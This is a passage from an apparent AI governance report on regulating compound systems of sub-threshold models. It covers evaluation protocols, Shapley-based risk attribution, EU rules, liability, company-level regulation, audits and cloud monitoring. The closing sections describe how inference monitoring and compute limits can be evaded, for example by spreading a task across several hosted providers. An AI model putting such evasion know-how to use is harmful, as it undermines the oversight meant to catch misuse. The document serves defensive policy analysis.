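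Partner models complicate the distinction between spurious and real failures. If a chemistry model's answer reaches the orchestrator in the wrong format, the failure is spurious, and a competent builder would fix it in minutes. If the orchestrator doesn't know the chemistry, METR would count that as a real failure. But once a suitable chemistry model is available, adding it may be just as easy as fixing the format. An evaluator therefore has to decide which partners to allow before deciding which failures are real.

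METR also reports wide ranges. It estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, but stresses that the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes (METR, 2026). For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. An eight-hour threshold on the same tasks would fall within the first range but above the second.

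METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 also considered near-future models, which added a form of safety margin. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. GPT-5 used a router to choose among several models, while METR's conclusion concerned models similar to GPT-5-Thinking, the reasoning model. Focusing on the strongest component makes sense for a router but would work badly for an orchestrator.

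### A protocol for the code-writing model

Suppose the developer of the code-writing model wants to publish its weights, and a rule sets a threshold at 50% success on cyber tasks that would take an expert eight hours. The evaluator could proceed as follows.

1. **Define the actor.** The evaluator assumes one skilled programmer with a month to work and $2,000 to spend on running models against 40 targets. That is $50 per target, or 50 million tokens at $1 per million. The programmer can use any open-weight model below the compute threshold.
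2. **Fix the partners.** For each of the other eleven roles in the assistant, the evaluator picks the eligible model with the best score on a test of that role, plus a reserve from a different developer. Testing every mix of first choices and reserves would take 2^11, or 2,048, line-ups. Replacing one partner at a time takes only 12.
3. **Use several scaffolds.** An orchestrator hands out the work in one scaffold, a fixed program passes it from model to model in another, and the team makes several independent attempts and checks them in a third. With 12 line-ups each, this gives 36 team set-ups. The code-writing model alone makes 37.
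4. **Screen them cheaply.** Each set-up attempts 40 practice tasks that would take an expert about an hour, with up to 5 million tokens per task. The evaluator keeps the two best teams and the one whose score was rising fastest at the end of the budget.
5. **Run the full test.** These three teams attempt 40 new eight-hour tasks three times each, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. So does the code-writing model alone, and so does the best team with an existing model in place of the code-writing one.

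The screening uses up to 7.4 billion tokens (37 × 40 × 5 million) and the full test up to 30 billion (5 × 40 × 3 × 50 million). At the assumed price, that many tokens would cost $37,400, not including staff and equipment. For comparison, METR (2024) designed an evaluation protocol for a small team with a few million dollars. The evaluator could reduce the computing cost by using optstop, AISI's tool for stopping tests early.

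The full test needs new tasks because the winner of the screening may have won by luck. If all 36 teams had a true success rate of 50% and their results varied independently, the best would probably score about 67% on 40 tasks. Its expected score on new tasks would still be 50%.

Screening with short tasks may eliminate a team that does well only with a large budget. Keeping the team whose score is rising fastest reduces that risk. AISI lists whether low-budget runs can predict high-budget ones as an open question.

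Suppose the code-writing model succeeds on 20% of tasks alone, while the three teams succeed on 38%, 46% and 55%. The best team's score was 41% after 10 million tokens. A fair report would include all of these figures, and would call the 55% a lower limit if the score was still rising at 50 million tokens. With 40 tasks, the margin of error around 55% is about 15 points either way, so the true rate could be on either side of the threshold. The rule has to specify whether to compare the threshold with the best estimate or with the upper end of the range. Halving the margin of error would take about four times as many tasks.

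The figures also depend on the programmer dividing the money equally. Someone who spent all $2,000 on one target could make 40 attempts instead of one. The evaluator should therefore also report how often at least one of the three attempts succeeded, which gives some idea of what more attempts would add.

The evaluator also needs to set a retest date, since partner models will improve. Six months would match the usual limit for updates under the EU Code. AISI estimated that time horizons on its cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. Over six months, these rates would multiply the horizon by 2.4 and 3.2. To stay under an eight-hour threshold until the retest, a system would need an initial horizon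 below about 3.3 hours at the slower rate, or 2.5 hours at the faster one. Teams of small open models may improve at a different rate from the frontier models behind these estimates.

The evaluation report shouldn't show attackers how to build the highest-scoring combination of models. The evaluator could publish the assumed actor, the budget and the range of scores, and give the list of partner models and the scaffolds only to the regulator. Outsiders couldn't then rerun the test, so a second evaluator with the same access should try to improve on the result.

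### Would a severe standard catch every model?

A decisive argument against worst-case testing, in which a model may be paired with any available partner, is that it would leave no model below the threshold. Even a useless model could cross it with a frontier model as its partner, so the rule would burden every developer without helping the regulator identify which models need attention.

This objection is weaker against the protocol above, which excludes partners above the compute threshold. A useless model can't get a high score there by being paired with a frontier model, so the result depends on what sub-threshold models can do together. If no team reaches the dangerous level, the code-writing model stays below the threshold. If a team reaches it only when the code-writing model is included, that is a good reason to look more closely at that model's release.

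The objection applies again if a team of existing models already passes, because any new model could join the team, do almost nothing and appear dangerous. The replacement test in the fifth step is meant to detect this. If the score barely falls when the new model is replaced, the regulator has learned that the ability is already widely available. This is useful to know, but it is a poor reason to restrict this particular model.

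Mild standards have the opposite problem, because a small staff of evaluators has only weeks to test what far more users will have years to explore. The Code partly makes up for this by giving evaluators access to the version of the model with the fewest safety measures, so that refusals don't hide its abilities. Evaluators can also use more computing power than most users would, but neither advantage helps them guess which models people will combine.

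The defined-actor standard deals best with both problems, but its results depend heavily on who chooses the actor. A developer could pass easily by assuming a novice with one chatbot, while a rival with a weaker model might fail because it assumed a well-funded team. Goemans and colleagues cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex scaffold around Claude Code in 2025, which was far beyond the abilities of the person *FUSE* assumes. The European Commission's Code already describes one group precisely, as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, but these are the attackers a provider must protect its model against, not those an evaluator must imitate. A regulator could define actors for testing in the same way and apply the same definitions to every developer.

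How severe the standard should be also depends on what happens when the threshold is crossed. A severe standard is reasonable if a high score only leads to another round of testing, since a false alarm then causes a delay of a few weeks. It is harder to justify if the score alone can block a release. The decision is difficult for open-weight models, because blocking a release denies the model to every legitimate user, but nobody can recall the weights after a mistaken release. For these models, the evaluator has good reason to add a safety margin to the defined-actor standard. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can start with a smaller margin and tighten access later.

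## When one more release carries a system over the line

A system built from sub-threshold models becomes possible once the last model it needs is released, although that model may be no more dangerous than the others. A regulator who tests combinations has to decide how much of the result to attribute to the newest model, and whether that share justifies blocking it.

### The marginal test

The cyber protocol described earlier replaces the code-writing model with an existing one to see how far the team's score falls. A more general version of that test measures what a release adds to everything already available. Let E be the set of models that a builder can already get, and V(E) the score of the best system that the builder could make from them. The marginal contribution of a new model m is

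Δ(m) = V(E ∪ {m}) − V(E)

or the best system possible with the new model minus the best possible without it. A builder can always ignore a model, so Δ is never negative. If the best existing team succeeds on 47% of the cyber tasks and the code-writing model raises that to 55%, Δ is 8 points and the release takes the best system past a threshold of 50%. If existing teams already reach 54%, Δ is only 1 point and the threshold is already behind them.

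The result depends on the assumed builder and partner models and on the date. The same weights might add 8 points in March and 1 point in June. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continually, likewise treats risk as changing with a model's data, computing resources and deployment.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that regulators can't get test results until a model is finished, or evidence of its downstream impact until it is deployed. An evaluator can measure Δ on the day of release, but not what the model will add to systems that include next year's models.

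### Three models and six release orders

Suppose A is an orchestrator, and B and C are specialists in the same subject. No model crosses the threshold alone, and B and C don't cross it together, but A crosses it with either specialist. A set of models has a value of 1 if it can cross the threshold and 0 if it can't. If the developers release A, then B, then C, the marginal contributions are 0, 1 and 0, so the whole increase is attributed to B. If they had released C before B, it would have been attributed to C, with no change to either model.

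The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members, removes this dependence on order. It is each model's average marginal contribution over all possible orders:

φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [V(P ∪ {i}) − V(P)]

Here n is the number of models, the sum runs over all n! possible orders (six for three models), and P is the set of models that come before model i in each order.

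| Release order | Release that makes the system possible |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A makes the system possible in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is two thirds. B and C each do so in one order, so their values are one sixth each.

### Release decisions and liability

The marginal test is the better guide to a release decision because it measures what the decision can still change. Once A is available, withholding B keeps the dangerous system out of reach, at least until C appears. B's Shapley value of one sixth understates the effect of releasing B, which would make the whole system possible.

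However, the marginal test is too lenient on A, which passes with a contribution of zero even if everyone expects a suitable specialist within months. A's developer could account for the specialists expected to follow. If B and C each have an independent 50% chance of appearing within a year, and either one would complete the system, releasing A creates a 75% chance that the system becomes possible within that year.

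But B's developer can also use forecasts as an excuse, arguing that C will soon appear anyway. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies count the risk they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A regulator could count expected partners but not expected substitutes. This would err towards caution and sometimes block a model a week before an equivalent appeared.

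Liability has to divide the cost of harm among developers and give them a reason to take care beforehand. Charging the full cost to the developer whose release completed the system does both badly. A's developer would pay nothing, and a specialist's developer could avoid liability by publishing before A, so the rule would encourage developers to rush their releases.

Courts commonly ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct, and this test also gives an odd result. If all three models are available and an attacker uses A and B, the attacker could have used C instead of B. B therefore doesn't count as a cause under this test, even though the attacker used it.

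| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal test, in release order A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Removing one model after all three are out | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of problem to a worker's exposure to asbestos at five mines run by different companies, where exposure at any two is enough to cause the disease. Each company can argue that the worker would have become ill without its mine. Some courts would still hold every company liable. The Shapley value would assign each company a fifth of the responsibility.

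The Shapley value suits liability better than the other two methods because a developer can't change its share by releasing earlier. But it gives C's developer a share of the liability for an attack that didn't involve C, whereas a court that counted only the models the attacker used would hold the developers of A and B liable for half each. It also doesn't account for how carefully each developer behaved, and a full calculation for twelve models would need a score for each of the 4,096 (2^12) possible sets. A court could start with the Shapley shares and then adjust them for fault.

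### Earlier releases that nobody can recall

If A runs only on its provider's servers, the provider can respond when B appears by checking customers' identities, refusing requests that look like part of an attack, or withdrawing A. If A has open weights, its developer can do none of this, so any restrictions have to come from B's developer.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can fully publish a green model, but only if the risk is acceptable for both the model itself and versions others might make from it, such as copies without its safety training. If a published model later moves into the red zone, the response has to come from the wider ecosystem.

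Their worst-case tests cover fine-tuning, distillation, merging and several other ways to alter a model, but not pairing an unaltered model with another one. Such a pairing can weaken one of the most durable protections for open models, which is filtering dangerous material out of the training data. Tse and colleagues explain that this filtering makes a model much harder to retrain for harm, but that the model can still use such material if a search tool supplies it. Another model could presumably supply it too.

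Staged release gives evaluators time to look for dangerous pairs of models. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then opened hosted access more widely, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This helps catch dangerous pairings with models that already exist or are about to appear, but not with a model that appears a year later.

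### The "similarly safe or safer" test

Under Appendix 2 of the European Commission's Code of Practice, a provider can reduce its duties by comparing a new model with a "safe reference model". The reference model must have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter appeared, or have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The provider must also know the reference model well, which the Code assumes if the provider developed it. A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if:

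- the provider foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen;
- the model scores no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible or immaterial differences;
- no known difference between the models, and no other evidence, suggests a material increase in risk.

The provider can then skip independent external evaluation of that risk. These provisions, like the rest of the safety chapter, don't cover the twelve-model assistant, but they are a detailed example of a rule that compares a model with what already exists.

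The Code compares single model versions, not the systems that people could build with them. This is usually adequate if the new model is no better than the reference model at anything and the reference model is just as easy to obtain, because a builder could use the reference model instead. If B is the reference model and C is no better, C passes both the Code's comparison and the marginal test.

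The comparison is less reliable if the benchmarks miss the ability that matters in a team. A specialist might score below a general reference model on every benchmark and still do the one step that an available orchestrator can't. The third condition should exclude such a model if its provider knows about the orchestrator, but a provider that never looks for partners may not know about it. Equal scores also shouldn't be enough if the reference model is hosted and the new one is open, since the Code treats the method of release as a source of risk.

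Appendix 2 partly prevents long chains of comparisons. A model that skipped parts of the assessment because it resembled a reference model probably can't become a reference itself, since it hasn't completed the full process. But a slightly stronger model can complete the process, pass and become the next reference. If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or carry out the skipped work, and by then anyone could have downloaded a model released with open weights.

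The Code makes a cruder comparison for security. A provider doesn't have to protect a model's weights from theft if the model's capabilities are inferior to those of at least one open-weight model. A thief gains little from a model that is worse at everything than a freely available one. But if "inferior" means worse overall, the exemption could leave a specialized model with one unusual strength unprotected.

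### Marginal risk and rivals' models

Arguments for open release often rely on marginal risk, the difference between the risk with a model and the risk under some baseline, such as the world without it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes OpenAI's assessment of its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, but other leading open models did about as well, so publishing it seemed to add little risk. However, similar scores don't show whether the new model would complement the others.

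Companies have applied the same reasoning to their safeguards. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of thirteen published safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to relax safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, OpenAI still treated the April 2025 framework as the foundation of its approach.

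For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues argue that lowering safeguards to a rival's level leaves total risk unchanged only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. They consider the last condition unlikely because models with different strengths can do more harm together than either could alone. If the rival's unprotected model is an orchestrator and the company's own model is a specialist, relaxing the specialist's safeguards gives attackers the part they were missing.

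Meta's February 2025 framework treated a model as critical only if a threat scenario would not occur without that particular model. If B and C were released on the same day after A, and either was enough to make the system possible, neither would count as critical because each could replace the other.

Anthropic's 2025 policy let the company lower its safeguards if a rival passed a capability threshold without equivalent protection. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to following those recommendations only where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this as more honest than retaining promises that a company won't keep, but raises the concern that others will use it as an excuse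 to weaken their own commitments.

A company that applies such a clause usually makes its own judgment of the gap between the models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave every company it assessed a score below 25% for defining tolerable risk in terms that outsiders could verify.

### How small steps add up

The marginal test has the same weakness as these clauses, because every release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose a rule permits any release with Δ below 5 points, and the best available system starts at 22%. Six releases that each add 4.9 points would all pass and bring the system to 51.4%. If a rule instead allows each release to increase risk by 10%, eight releases can more than double it.

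*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls this kind of comparison a "post-AI" baseline. A "pre-AI" baseline is fixed at an earlier level of technology, such as that of 2023. For open weights, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparisons with a developer's previous open release as a "slippery slope". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that most mature safety-critical industries judge a system against a stable baseline. AI companies, by contrast, use several different ones.

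Anthropic uses a fixed baseline in at least one threshold. For novel chemical and biological weapons, it asks whether a well-funded team could use a model to do work that would otherwise require a rare specialist. Its example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

A fixed baseline stops the drift but doesn't settle how to treat the next release. Once existing models can form a system that scores 51%, blocking a new model that adds nothing makes nobody safer. A regulator therefore needs both V and Δ. While the best available system is below the threshold, the regulator can block any release that would take it across, even if Δ is small. Once the system has crossed, Δ is more useful for judging new releases, and the government also has to reduce the danger from the models already available.

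In the example, this rule would block the sixth release even though it adds the same 4.9 points as each of the five before it. The regulator could make this fairer by dividing the 28 points of room among developers in advance. *CENTRY* suggests a similar approach, with a "risk budget" for each component of an AI system. But an ability that two models have only in combination doesn't clearly belong to either budget, so the regulator would still need a rule for dividing it between the two.

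### Publishing narrow models and closing general ones

A simpler policy would be to publish narrow models, such as B and C, and keep general ones, such as A, behind a hosted interface where the provider could watch for misuse. This would work well if A were the only available orchestrator, but an ordinary program or a small open model can also fill that role. A hosted orchestrator may also receive only harmless-looking parts of a task while open specialists do the rest on the builder's own computer.

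Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a more detailed scheme for regulators to administer. Tier 1 is for learning, and its models can have open weights and anonymous users. Tier 2 is for research and development, with controls that increase with capability. Tier 3 covers frontier AI, whose weights stay private. The regulator gives a system the highest tier indicated by any of four measures:

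T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

These measures are its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of errors or misuse in its field, and a combination of its declared use and demonstrated safety.

In principle, the scheme assigns tiers to both models and systems, since Toh and Jain use "AI system" to mean language models and the agents built on them. A regulator could therefore put the twelve-model assistant in Tier 3 even if every component was in Tier 1. But Tier 1 models don't require registration or traceability, so the regulator might never learn that the system exists. The formula takes the highest tier across four properties of one system, and it can't be used to infer the tier of a combination from the tiers of its parts.

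Toh and Jain argue that the tiers keep failures contained, because a safety failure in a Tier 1 system "does not confer Tier 3 capability". This assumes that several Tier 1 systems can't reach Tier 3 together. Elsewhere, they emphasise that evaluating a model is weak evidence of what others make from it by merging it or placing it inside an agent. They accept this uncertainty for low-capability models because even an unprotected version can do only limited harm. For A and B, the harm would also have to stay limited when the two are used together.

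The scheme still improves on simply dividing models into narrow and general, because it places a model specialized in a dangerous field, such as biological design, in a higher tier than an equally capable general model. If B and C were specialized in such a field, the regulator might restrict them even though they could do little else.

### Retests, a register and stricter rules for orchestrators

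The Code's triggers for a new report include changes to a provider's own model, as well as serious incidents and near misses involving similar models. Another company's release could also count under a broad trigger for developments that make an earlier assessment materially inaccurate. By contrast, Tse and colleagues recommend retesting after changes to the developer's own model, such as new training data, new agent abilities or a different release method.

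A developer can't recall an open-weight model that fails a retest, but the result could still lead to warnings for likely targets, action by websites that host the model, and stricter conditions for the next specialist model. The number of tests is a more practical problem with retesting. If 200 models are available and 20 new ones appear each month, retesting every available model after each release would take about 4,000 tests a month. Testing each new model once in combination with the existing ones would take only 20 rounds of tests a month, and the regulator could limit these to models that are unusually good at some role.

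Evaluators also need to know which models are available. A register with each model's scores in different roles would give every developer the same baseline. Tse and colleagues describe research on a searchable atlas of public models that can detect which ones derive from others. The register could help attackers choose models to combine, so the regulator might publish the names but keep the scores private. The register would never be complete, because public repositories host millions of models and people can disguise where a modified copy came from.

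A's two-thirds share comes from its scarcity, not from its role as an orchestrator, so it doesn't by itself justify stricter rules for orchestrators. With n interchangeable specialists, A makes the system possible unless it is released first, so its share is n/(n + 1), or 10/11 with ten specialists. If there were instead ten interchangeable orchestrators and only one specialist, which any of them could use, the specialist's share would be 10/11.

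General models that can direct others are already common, while a model that can plan a difficult laboratory procedure may be rare. Training a model as an orchestrator may also matter less than access to good worker models, as it did in NVIDIA's experiment. A rule aimed at the scarcest role would therefore make more sense than one aimed at orchestrators. But the scarcest role can change with each release, so a developer might start training a model under one standard and finish under another.

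## Applying the threshold to systems, companies or computing providers

A builder that connects twelve downloaded models into one assistant already has some legal duties, but they depend on the assistant's purpose and on whether it harms someone. Unusual capability alone does not require the builder to test the assistant for dangerous abilities under any of the European or American rules described so far. The fourth premise, that no other rule applies to whoever assembles the system, is therefore too broad, but it is mostly true of the precautions that thresholds are meant to trigger. Reformers have proposed assigning those precautions to the system's builder, to large AI companies as a whole, or to the cloud companies whose computers run the models.

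### Who answers for the assistant in the European Union

Suppose a small company downloads the twelve models, writes the software that connects them and sells the assistant in Europe. Under the AI Act, each developer is responsible for its own model, and the company is responsible for the assistant as the provider of an AI system. The company's duties depend mainly on what the assistant is for. The Act bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses, and requires providers to tell people when they are talking to a machine. Writing code and planning experiments are not on the high-risk list, but choosing job applicants is. If the company sold the same twelve models as a tool for sorting job applications, it would need a risk-management system, technical documentation and human oversight.

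Even those requirements don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws. A high-risk system on the market before the relevant date stays exempt until its provider significantly changes its design. Lawyers could dispute whether replacing one model out of twelve is a significant change.

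The Act also exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to the transparency rules. A group that releases the assistant's software under such a licence may therefore have almost no duties under the Act.

A new ban in the July regulation applies to AI systems regardless of their training compute or how many models they contain. A provider may not sell a system intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a system that foreseeably and reproducibly makes such images, unless its provider has taken reasonable and adequate precautions. If two models could produce the images only when connected, whoever sold the combination would still be responsible. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for help with weapons or cyberattacks, although a regulator can recognise a banned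 image more easily than a dangerous level of scientific help.

### When one company makes both the models and the system

The July regulation also makes the AI Office the only supervisor of an AI system built on a general-purpose model if the same provider, or two providers in the same corporate group, developed both the system and the model. National authorities still supervise such systems in certain areas, including critical infrastructure, the courts and products with their own safety laws.

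For systems within its remit, the AI Office can demand access and explanations, inspect premises, appoint outside experts, impose fines and order a product off the market. A company that defies it can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

If one company trained all twelve models and built the assistant, the AI Office could examine the models and the assistant together. If twelve other companies trained the models, the AI Office would supervise the models and a national authority would supervise the assistant. It is unclear what happens if the builder trained only the orchestrator and downloaded the other eleven models, because the regulation refers to "the model and the system" having the same developer, with "model" in the singular.

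These powers help with enforcement, but they don't create new safety duties. Even if one company made the whole system, the systemic-risk duties would still depend on each model separately. The AI Office could inspect the assistant and find it alarmingly capable, yet have no rule to enforce against it because it is neither high-risk nor banned. The Office's best response might be to designate the orchestrator as a systemic-risk model because of the tools it can use, if the Commission accepts that reading of the Act.

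### Liability and sector law

Liability law applies to more builders because it doesn't depend on training compute or test scores. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Someone injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A company that sells the assistant is liable for a defect in a model it chose to include, and that model's developer may be liable too. Developers who give away open-source software outside any business activity are exempt, so the builder may be the only party an injured person can sue.

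The injured person still has to show a defect and a causal link to the harm. This may be simple if the assistant gives a laboratory worker a procedure that causes an explosion. But if a criminal uses the assistant to plan an attack, it did what its user asked, and a court might find no defect or blame only the criminal. A small builder can't pay for a disaster that costs far more than the company is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it less reason to take care than it gives a large company. Liability law doesn't require either company to run tests beforehand.

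Sector law leaves different gaps and overlaps. A builder that sells the assistant as a medical device may have to follow medical-device law, the AI Act and liability law for the same software. In July, the European Union tried to reduce such duplication by letting the Commission limit AI Act requirements where a product law already gives equivalent protection. Few sector laws apply to a general assistant, because it isn't made for any particular sector.

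In the United States, California's SB 53 imposes nothing on a builder that has never trained a frontier model. Ordinary negligence law leaves much the same gap as European liability law. South Korea's law comes closest to covering such a builder, but only if officials add up the compute of all twelve models.

### Duties on builders of unusually capable systems

Goemans and colleagues would exempt most builders from safety duties, because most language apps, legal assistants and customer-service agents don't make AI meaningfully more capable. They would give these duties to the provider of a system that is significantly more capable than its base model, such as an outside company's coding assistant or general-purpose agent. That provider knows what it has built, so it is best placed to take at least some of the responsibility. It would evaluate its system and add safeguards much as model developers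 do today, especially if the system is for coding, cybersecurity or AI research.

The twelve-model assistant has no single base model, so a regulator would have to compare it with its best component. The size of the gain is also a poor trigger by itself. Suppose a rule covers systems that succeed on at least 50% of a set of dangerous tasks. A system that scores 25% is well below that level, even if its best component scores only 5% and the gain is 20 points. But a gain of just 4 points is enough to reach it if the best component scores 48% and the system scores 52%. The duty to take precautions should therefore depend on what the whole system can do. The gain is more useful for dividing responsibility between the builder and the models' developers.

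Finding the builders whose systems meet the threshold is difficult. A handful of companies train frontier models, but thousands connect models to other software, and a builder may not know that its system is unusually capable until it runs the tests the rule would require. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their emphasis on a few critical uses suggests a partial answer. A rule could require a short screening test from companies that sell systems for those uses, and a full evaluation only from those whose systems do well. This would miss a general assistant that could be used for hacking if its builder never advertised it for that purpose.

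Model developers can help the builder by publishing detailed descriptions of their models and explaining the limits of their tests. This works best for a system built around one model. A builder combining twelve models would learn little about what they can do together from descriptions based on testing each model alone.

Some researchers would wait before directly regulating builders, the companies that adapt or build on models. Ansari cites work arguing that voluntary guidance and duties on model developers should come first, although builders are still an essential part of the supply chain. Waiting is reasonable while combinations of small models cannot carry out a complete dangerous task, but it is riskier if nobody measures how close they are and builders have no duty to report their results.

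Goemans and colleagues also discuss rules for AI agents, which are systems that act with little supervision. Each agent could carry a unique identifier, have limits on what it may access, and follow a common protocol for communicating with other agents. An identifier would help investigators trace an action to the agent's builder, provided the builder cooperates or uses a platform that enforces the protocol.

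### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, reject a single model's training compute as the trigger for regulation, partly because powerful AI systems now combine several models. They would instead regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful models and systems. The rules would apply to a company once its annual spending on AI research or computing passed a set amount.

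American regulators already oversee banks and insurers at the company level, because their products change too quickly for a separate rule on each one. An AI developer's duties could also cover the whole company, including how it protects research secrets and whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems. Officials would no longer have to decide whether training compute includes failed runs, synthetic data or the work of AI systems that design other AI systems.

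OpenAI's o1-mini illustrates the problem with model-based triggers. OpenAI released this small model in September 2024, and it beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed that month, would almost certainly not have covered it. A trigger based on company spending would have covered OpenAI and therefore its small models too.

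Regulating companies would also stop a large developer from avoiding duties by dividing one powerful system into many smaller models, but only if the spending trigger is low enough. Training all twelve models takes 1.08×10^26 FLOP. On A100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed, that is about 240 million chip-hours, or $240 million at an assumed $1 per chip-hour. A trigger of $100 million a year would cover a company that trained them all within one year, but a trigger of $1 billion would not if the company had few other expenses.

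No realistic spending trigger would cover the small company that downloaded the models. Goemans and colleagues argue that open-weight models and scattered development significantly limit company regulation, because they spread responsibility over many organisations. They add that licensing can protect established companies from competitors, and that internal safety rules can become a paperwork exercise.

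The company regulation that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose is aimed at about five to ten American firms, and they don't offer it as the only safeguard. Perhaps its main purpose for now is to help officials and the public understand new risks before they become serious. This approach works well if dangerous abilities appear in those firms' systems well before anyone can reproduce them by combining open models. The experiments with small models are consistent with this so far. But a large company learns mostly about its own models, so officials who rely on its reports may get no warning about a combination of twelve models from other developers.

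### Audits that cover systems

A law or contract can require independent experts to check a company's safety claims using confidential information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) expressly includes compound systems in its definition of the frontier, which covers general-purpose "models and systems" no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. A frontier developer can be a company that trains models or one that significantly extends an existing model, for example by adding tools or other major system-level features.

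This definition could include the assistant's builder even though it trained no models. It would exclude a company that only integrates other people's systems without making them significantly more capable. The auditors would examine the whole organisation, because testing one component alone can lead to a wrong conclusion about the system. Their findings would expire automatically when an important assumption stopped being true, which suits a product whose builder can replace any of twelve models overnight.

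Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. They recommend the lowest, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for all frontier AI. They recommend the next level for the companies closest to the state of the art. At that level, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. The two highest levels are meant to detect subtler errors and eventually rule out significant deception, but they are not yet feasible.

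The scheme fits the twelve-model assistant poorly in other ways. It is mainly for closed-weight models, and only part of it applies to open-weight ones. Under the scheme, an audit of a company that builds on other models is also fully credible only if auditors have checked those models. The assistant's builder might therefore need audits of twelve developers, but some have no reason to cooperate and a few may no longer exist.

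The one-year limit also removes a system from the definition once it falls more than a year behind the frontier, even though it can still do everything it could before. This is a sensible way to direct scarce experts to the least understood systems. It is less suitable as a permanent threshold for help with a weapon, because that help doesn't become safer when better models appear.

Brundage and colleagues present audits as one layer of protection and would add checks on particular uses, so audits need not solve every problem with small builders. In the United States, audits of the largest developers may soon be routine. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A company that only assembles other developers' small models would probably not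 count as a frontier developer.

### Limits and monitoring at cloud providers

A compound system uses computing power every time it runs, and its builders often rent that power from cloud companies. Goemans and colleagues describe how these companies could look for misuse by verifying customers' identities, scanning a small share of activity for dangerous content, or watching for unusual patterns in inference compute. These methods work best together. For example, if a scanner flagged possible pathogen work and the same customer's computing use suddenly rose, the provider might inspect selected records, unless the customer was a verified laboratory doing its normal work.

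Much of the basic technology for monitoring, verifying or restricting inference already exists. Ansari examined twenty ways of doing this, using evidence from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. For fifteen of them, at least one major provider already used the underlying commercial technology. These include counting tokens in each request, linking requests to an account, limiting how fast a customer can use a model, filtering outputs and shutting down a running service.

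Regulators may not be able to rely on all fifteen, however. Ansari rated whether the technology was in use, then separately considered whether developers, service operators, users or people who modify models could defeat it. None of the twenty methods was adequate against a service operator with the resources of a state. A person who fine-tunes a model can remove safeguards built into its weights, although controls on the provider's platform may survive. Identity checks are also harder for inference than for training. Training customers are few and book large jobs in advance, while inference customers send huge numbers of small requests, often from automated programs.

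A simple limit on inference compute would have trouble separating an attack from ordinary business. Suppose each of the assistant's models has 100 billion parameters, and an attack on one target takes 50 million tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, the attack uses

2 × 10^11 × 5×10^7 = 10^19 FLOP

or one millionth of the European training threshold. One A100 chip running at its rated speed could do this in about nine hours. Forty such attacks would take one chip about 15 days. Real systems run more slowly, but many businesses rent far more computing power than this for harmless work. A limit low enough to flag the attack would flag them too.

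If the builder uses hosted models instead, it can spread the work among twelve providers. The provider of the chemistry model sees questions about papers, and the provider of the code model sees requests for software. To connect these records, the companies would have to share information about their customers quickly. Ansari notes that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring records for 30 days by default, while Google's cloud service keeps them for 60 or 90 days, depending on the model.

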